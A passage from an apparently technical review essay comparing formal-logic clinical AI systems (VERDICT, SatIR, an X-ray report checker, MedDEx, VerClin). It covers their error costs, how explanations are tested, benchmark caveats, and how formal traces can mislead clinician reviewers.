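Correcting all ten translation errors would raise accuracy from 83.7% to 86.5%. The breakdown has no category for facts misread from the patient's note and omits translation errors that happened to produce the right verdict.

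### Wrong exclusions and wrong inclusions

F1 gives equal weight to precision and recall, but the two kinds of mistake don't cost the same. The GPT-4.1 results correspond to roughly these numbers of patient–trial pairs:

| Method | Suitable pairs rejected | Unsuitable pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| VERDICT | 34 | 19 |
| Direct prompt | 21 | 45 |

Suppose a wrong rejection is r times as costly as a wrong acceptance. The total costs are then:

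```
VERDICT:         34r + 19
direct prompt:   21r + 45
```

The totals are equal when r = 2. If a wrong rejection is more than twice as bad as a wrong acceptance, the direct prompt is better, despite its lower F1. VERDICT's developers argue that wrong rejections are usually worse, partly because a trial may be a patient's only remaining treatment option. A wrong acceptance could still expose the patient to an unsuitable treatment if the trial site's own review misses it.

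The direct prompt's balance between the two errors also depends heavily on the model. Its recall was 92% with GPT-4.1 but 65% with GPT-4o, while VERDICT's stayed at about 88%. A hospital that changed models could therefore start rejecting many more suitable patients, even with the same prompt. VERDICT's users can shift the balance deliberately by editing the policy for missing facts.

### Testing whether the stated reason matters

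An explanation helps a reviewer only if the reason it gives led to the decision. For a rejected patient, VERDICT finds the smallest set of facts that would have to change for the patient to qualify. It uses a MaxSMT solver, which treats the trial's formula as fixed and keeps as many of the facts about the patient as it can.

Suppose a 58-year-old meets the invented trial's age, diabetes and HbA1c conditions but has severe renal impairment and is not on dialysis. The patient would qualify if they either did not have severe renal impairment or were on dialysis, and the solver may return either change. Nobody should start dialysis to enter a diabetes trial, and the developers warn against presenting these results to patients as medical guidance. The results also show which entry in a record someone could alter to make the patient qualify, so the developers recommend logging any later change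 to that entry.

The developers tested whether such reasons control the verdict:

1. The matcher rejects a patient and gives its reasons.
2. A language model edits the patient's note as little as possible so that the reasons no longer apply.
3. Another language model checks the edit and discards bad ones.
4. The same matcher reads the edited note and decides again.

If the reasons were the real ones, the verdict should change to "eligible". With GPT-5 editing and checking the notes, the results were:

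| Matcher, using GPT-4.1 | Edited notes that passed the check | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| VERDICT | 388 | 84.3% |
| Criterion-by-criterion reasoning | 866 | 65.0% |
| Direct prompt that also lists the changes needed | 807 | 57.7% |
| Direct prompt | 464 | 48.9% |
| ZSPM | 417 | 26.6% |

VERDICT would score 100% if the developers changed the facts directly in its formula, because the solver computes the reasons and the verdict from the same statements. The developers attribute its lower score mainly to poor edits to the notes and to errors in rereading the edited notes.

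A clinician audited some of the edits that had passed the check and judged seven of VERDICT's 15 valid, compared with 14 of the direct prompt's 18. Some of VERDICT's edited notes were medically incoherent, and others still contained the reason for rejection. This may be because VERDICT supplies formal atoms with target values, which are harder to turn into a plausible note than a reason in ordinary words. After adjusting for the audit, the developers estimate that 80.9% of VERDICT's verdicts change, compared with 51.4% of the direct prompt's. The intervals are wide (56% to 95% and 40% to 68%), so the size of VERDICT's advantage is uncertain.

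Even a perfect score would not show that the reason is right. For example, a formula might treat "unless on dialysis" as a second exclusion and reject a patient with severe renal impairment who is on dialysis. The solver would report that both facts must change. If someone then edited both, the verdict would change and the test would be scored as a success, although the original patient was eligible under the trial's text.

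### Finding suitable trials

SatIR works one step earlier, searching thousands of trials for ones that might suit a patient. Zhou and colleagues compared it with text-based methods, including TrialGPT, which has a language model write keywords and then searches by text similarity. They searched for three kinds of trial: those that treat the patient's main complaint, those that treat any of the patient's conditions, and those relevant to any condition. The ranges below cover all three searches.

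| Patients and trials | Source of the correct answers | SatIR's recall | Best rival's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 patients, 3,621 trials | GPT-5 as judge | 92–94% | 54–70% |
| 59 patients, 3,621 trials | original human labels | 42–76% | 50–85% |
| 50 patients, 2,658 trials | GPT-5 as judge | 80–86% | 25–34% |
| 50 patients, 2,658 trials | official human labels | 45–54% | 16–27% |

SatIR leads in three rows and trails in one. Zhou and colleagues give little weight to the original labels for the 59 patients, because the labels cover only some of the pairs and record whether a doctor would refer the patient, not whether the patient is eligible. SatIR had the highest precision on those labels.

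The rows with GPT-5 as judge have weaknesses too. GPT-5 also repaired SatIR's formulas, so as judge it could accept its own misreadings. It judged only trials that at least one method had found, so a trial that every method missed doesn't lower any method's recall. Two clinicians reviewed 27 of its decisions; one accepted 25 and the other 24. The official human labels for the 50 patients are the best evidence for SatIR, since GPT-5 had no part in them.

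Despite its higher recall, SatIR found at least one suitable trial for only a few more patients than TrialGPT. In the search for treatments of the main complaint, it did so for 39 of the 59 patients, compared with 35 for TrialGPT, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

To study SatIR's misses, Zhou and colleagues let TrialGPT return 200 trials per patient. It found 74 apparently suitable results that SatIR had missed. They set aside 17 as judge errors or unresolved cases and sorted the remaining 57:

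| Source of the miss | Results |
|---|---|
| Translation of the patient's note | 14 |
| Translation of the trial | 13 |
| Patient's record less specific than the trial | 8 |
| Fact missing from the patient's record | 6 |
| Other, including deliberate limits of the design | 16 |

Translation errors therefore caused 27 of the 57 clear misses, or 47%. A patient–trial pair counts once for each kind of search that missed it, so some pairs appear more than once among the 57. For one patient, SatIR's failure to infer leg pain on walking caused at least four of the misses, because two trials were each missed in two searches.

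### Local errors and wide repairs

That patient's case illustrates an argument in SatIR's *Failure Case Analysis*. A developer can trace each wrong decision to a particular atom, code or assumption, and correcting that component repairs every patient–trial pair that depended on it. A language model that answers directly has no such component to correct. If it misjudges one patient, a developer can change the prompt, but can't tell which other patients the change will affect.

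The argument is strongest for shared parts, such as the link between two medical concepts. It is weaker for the language-model steps, because a new instruction to the parser can change its other translations. SatIR makes the stronger claim that a repair is immediate and permanent, with no need to re-evaluate the whole collection.

A repair applied to many trials can also spread a new error. SatIR translated "over 15 years" as "age > 15", so a 15-year-old missed a trial. The proposed correction changes the comparison sign in every trial with the same pattern, but some of those trials may mean "older than 15", and the correction would wrongly admit 15-year-olds to them. The database makes it easy to list every trial that a repair would change, and a solver can produce an example patient whose result would change. A clinician still has to decide which result is right for each trial.

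### Checking draft X-ray reports

A solver can also check a decision that a model has already made. Singh and colleagues apply this to draft reports that AI models write from chest X-rays. Each draft has a findings section, which describes the image, and an impression, which gives the diagnoses. The check works as follows:

1. A small language model, GPT-OSS-20B, turns the findings into a fixed list of true/false atoms.
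2. A program matches words in the impression to a fixed list of diagnoses.
3. Z3 tests each diagnosis against medical rules that GPT-5.2 drafted and clinicians corrected.

One rule might be that a blunted costophrenic angle, where the sharp corner between the ribs and the diaphragm looks rounded, implies pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. For each diagnosis d, Z3 receives the query:

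```
findings ∧ rules ∧ ¬d
```

"Unsat" means that the findings force the diagnosis. The result sorts every diagnosis into one of four groups:

| | Findings force it | Findings don't force it |
|---|---|---|
| In the impression | supported | unsupported |
| Not in the impression | missed | correctly left out |

For the seven image-reading models in the study, the findings supported 95.6% to 99.4% of the stated diagnoses. The impressions included 83.9% to 97.2% of the diagnoses that necessarily followed from the findings.

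Singh and colleagues then deleted the unsupported diagnoses and compared the rest with labels from two public collections of X-rays. Precision rose and recall fell for every model on both collections, but the size of the gain relative to the loss varied. For Google's MedGemma-27B, the deletions raised precision by 17.8 percentage points and lowered recall by 3.3 points on one collection. On the other, they raised precision by 0.2 points and lowered recall by 6.0, so the deleted diagnoses had been right almost as often as the ones that remained.

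Whether the lost recall is worthwhile depends on the diagnosis. Singh and colleagues think it is, because fewer false alarms mean fewer needless scans and procedures. But missing a collapsed lung can be far worse than ordering an extra scan, and the filter does not account for this difference.

The paper reports soundness of 93% to 98% after filtering, which is hard to interpret. It defines soundness as the share of stated diagnoses that the findings support, so it should be 100% once the filter has deleted the others. Either the column measures something else, or the software did not delete every unsupported diagnosis.

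The check has no access to the image. If the model describes a blunted angle that isn't there, Z3 certifies the resulting diagnosis of pleural effusion as supported. Singh and colleagues state that the guarantee also depends on the translation and the medical rules. Experts in formal verification examined 100 translations and found no errors, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

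### Letting rules or models follow a guideline

The studies so far do not separate how well a model reads the text from how well it applies the rules. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) separates the two. In its system, MedDEx, a language model reads a patient's record and fills in a fixed list of values. Ordinary code then works out the stage of the cancer and selects the part of the guideline that applies, and the model writes the treatment plan. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 drafted the code, which the researchers reviewed and tested.

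On cases of lung cancer, the task was to choose the right one of nine guideline scenarios. A language model and the code received the same patient facts and the correct stage. Each row in the table up to the last adds something to the model's prompt or method:

| Who chose the scenario | All cases correct | Metastatic cases correct |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a list of scenarios | 38.3% | 4.9% |
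| + the guideline's rules for each scenario | 59.5% | 49.1% |
| + step-by-step reasoning | 58.3% | 52.1% |
| + nine worked examples | 35.4% | 11.0% |
| + majority vote of five answers | 36.1% | 12.5% |
| Fixed code | 79.9% | 86.8% |

The best prompt scored 20 points below the code, and more reasoning didn't help. But the code's accuracy depended on its input. It chose correctly in 67.0% of cases when given the values and stage that MedDEx produced. When given a free-text description of the patient and a stage predicted by the model, it chose correctly in 24.7%, well below what a prompted model achieved with good input.

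Lu and colleagues tested only models with seven or eight billion parameters, so a current frontier model might close much of the gap. They also inferred the correct scenarios from keywords in clinicians' treatment plans. When they scored only the broad group of scenarios, step-by-step reasoning and the code both scored 94.2%. On a separate multiple-choice test of guideline decisions, MedDEx scored 69.7% and the best competing method scored 69.4%.

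*Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes VerClin, which uses formal rules more loosely. It matches a conversation with a patient to a catalogue of guidelines, uses several specialist prompts to review the matches, and gives the accepted guidelines to GPT-5.2, which writes the answer.

VerClin's logic has four values: entailed, contradicted, both and unknown. "Both" is for records that contradict themselves. Suppose one entry records that a patient with severe renal impairment is on dialysis and another records that the patient is not. In ordinary logic, these entries would entail any conclusion, including that the patient is eligible. In VerClin's logic, "on dialysis" and "not on dialysis" are each "both", and so is the exclusion "severe renal impairment and not on dialysis". A guideline with that exclusion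 stays unresolved until someone settles the contradiction.

VerClin also allows for unequal costs when it orders the guidelines for GPT-5.2. Each one gets a number, and lower numbers come first:

```
1 + priority (critical 0, high 1, medium 2, low 3)
  + strength of the match (strong 0, moderate 1, weak 2)
```

A critical guideline with weak evidence scores 3 and comes before a low-priority guideline with strong evidence, which scores 4. A possible blood clot in the lung can therefore appear near the top even when it is unlikely.

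| System | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional | LLMEval-Med subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 40.4 | 46.9 | 85.3 |
| GPT-5.2 with five retrieved guidelines | 45.7 | 69.9 | 90.5 |
| VerClin | 50.4 | 74.4 | 90.5 |

On HealthBench Professional, a set of tasks from clinicians' chats, retrieving guideline text alone accounts for most of the gain. VerClin adds 4 to 5 points on the two HealthBench sets and nothing on the third. Fan and colleagues drew the guidelines from the benchmarks' scoring material and corrected the rules using failures on the same benchmarks. They acknowledge that their results are fitted to these tests and may not carry over to new ones.

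### Putting the result back into words

Clinicians rarely read formulas, so most systems add a second translation, from the solver's result into prose. VERDICT leaves the verdict unchanged and has a language model write the explanation from the verdict, the facts and the assumptions. The developers do not describe any step that compares the explanation with the solver's output.

In one of their published examples, a ten-year-old boy who snores heavily is matched against a trial that requires a stable medical history with no change in medicines that affect sleepiness. Three other matchers flagged that his record doesn't mention medicines. VERDICT's explanation lists the requirement as met, but further down lists changes in medicines among the things to confirm. A reader who stops at "met" would mistake an assumption for a recorded fact. The direct prompt made a more serious mistake by rejecting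 him for his age because the trial did not specify that it accepts children. The reference answer was "eligible".

The explanation for the man with a suspected lung clot has a similar problem. It describes his age as "decisive", although the verdict also depends on 12 unconfirmed items.

A language model can also hide an error in the formula. Suppose the formula for the invented exclusion is the wrong version, which rejects dialysis patients. If the model that writes the explanation has also seen the trial's text, it may write "no severe renal impairment unless on dialysis", which is correct English for a rule that the solver never applied. A fixed program would print the formula's actual structure:

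| Formula in use | Fixed wording |
|---|---|
| ¬(severe ∧ ¬dialysis) | NOT (severe renal impairment AND NOT on dialysis) |
| ¬severe ∧ ¬dialysis | NOT severe renal impairment AND NOT on dialysis |

The wording is clumsy, but a clinician can compare it with the criterion and see which patients the second version excludes. Fluent paraphrases are easier to read, but they may not match the rule, so a clinician's approval of the paraphrase does not confirm that the rule is correct.

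### What clinicians can check

A clinician can check a trial's formula once, before the system uses it, and any correction then applies to every patient. The facts are different for each patient, so somebody has to check them each time.

Clinicians notice when a model misinterprets the purpose of part of a trial, an error that other checks miss. One trial in SatIR's evaluation compared a new rapid test for infections with an approved laboratory test. GPT-5 treated a positive result on the approved test as an entry requirement and judged a patient ineligible. A clinician pointed out that the laboratory test was there to validate the new one, so the patient could take part.

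VERDICT's developers warn that a formal trace can make reviewers less careful. The trace proves that the verdict follows from the encoded facts and rules, but a language model supplied both. A reviewer who trusts the proof may examine the extracted facts less closely than they would in an ordinary written explanation. For the invented patient, a system that misattributes the father's treatment could show:

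> Exclusion does not apply. On dialysis: yes ("on dialysis").

The logic is valid and the quotation is genuine, so the error is visible only from the word before the quotation in the note, "father". The developers recommend displaying the extracted evidence and related criteria at least as prominently as the solver's result. Showing the whole phrase instead of the shortest matching quotation would also help.

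The developers' own comparison of explanations gives some reason for concern. A clinician on the team compared VERDICT's explanations with those of two other matchers in 32 blind comparisons, 16 for each rival. The clinician preferred VERDICT's in 24 and the rival's in three, with five ties. Sorted by whether VERDICT's verdict matched the reference answer, the results were:

| VERDICT's verdict | VERDICT's explanation preferred | Tie | Rival's preferred |
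|---|---|---|---|
| matched the reference | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| did not match | 13 | 1 | 2 |

The clinician liked VERDICT's explanations at least as much when the verdict was apparently wrong as when it was right. The developers take this as a sign that the explanations are useful in themselves, and a good list of things to confirm can help even when the verdict is wrong. But the preference also means that a clear, well-organised explanation is no sign that the decision is right. The comparison used one clinician and some debatable reference answers, so it can't distinguish between these interpretations. A direct test would be to plant wrong facts in the explanations and count how many reviewers notice them, with and without the formal trace.
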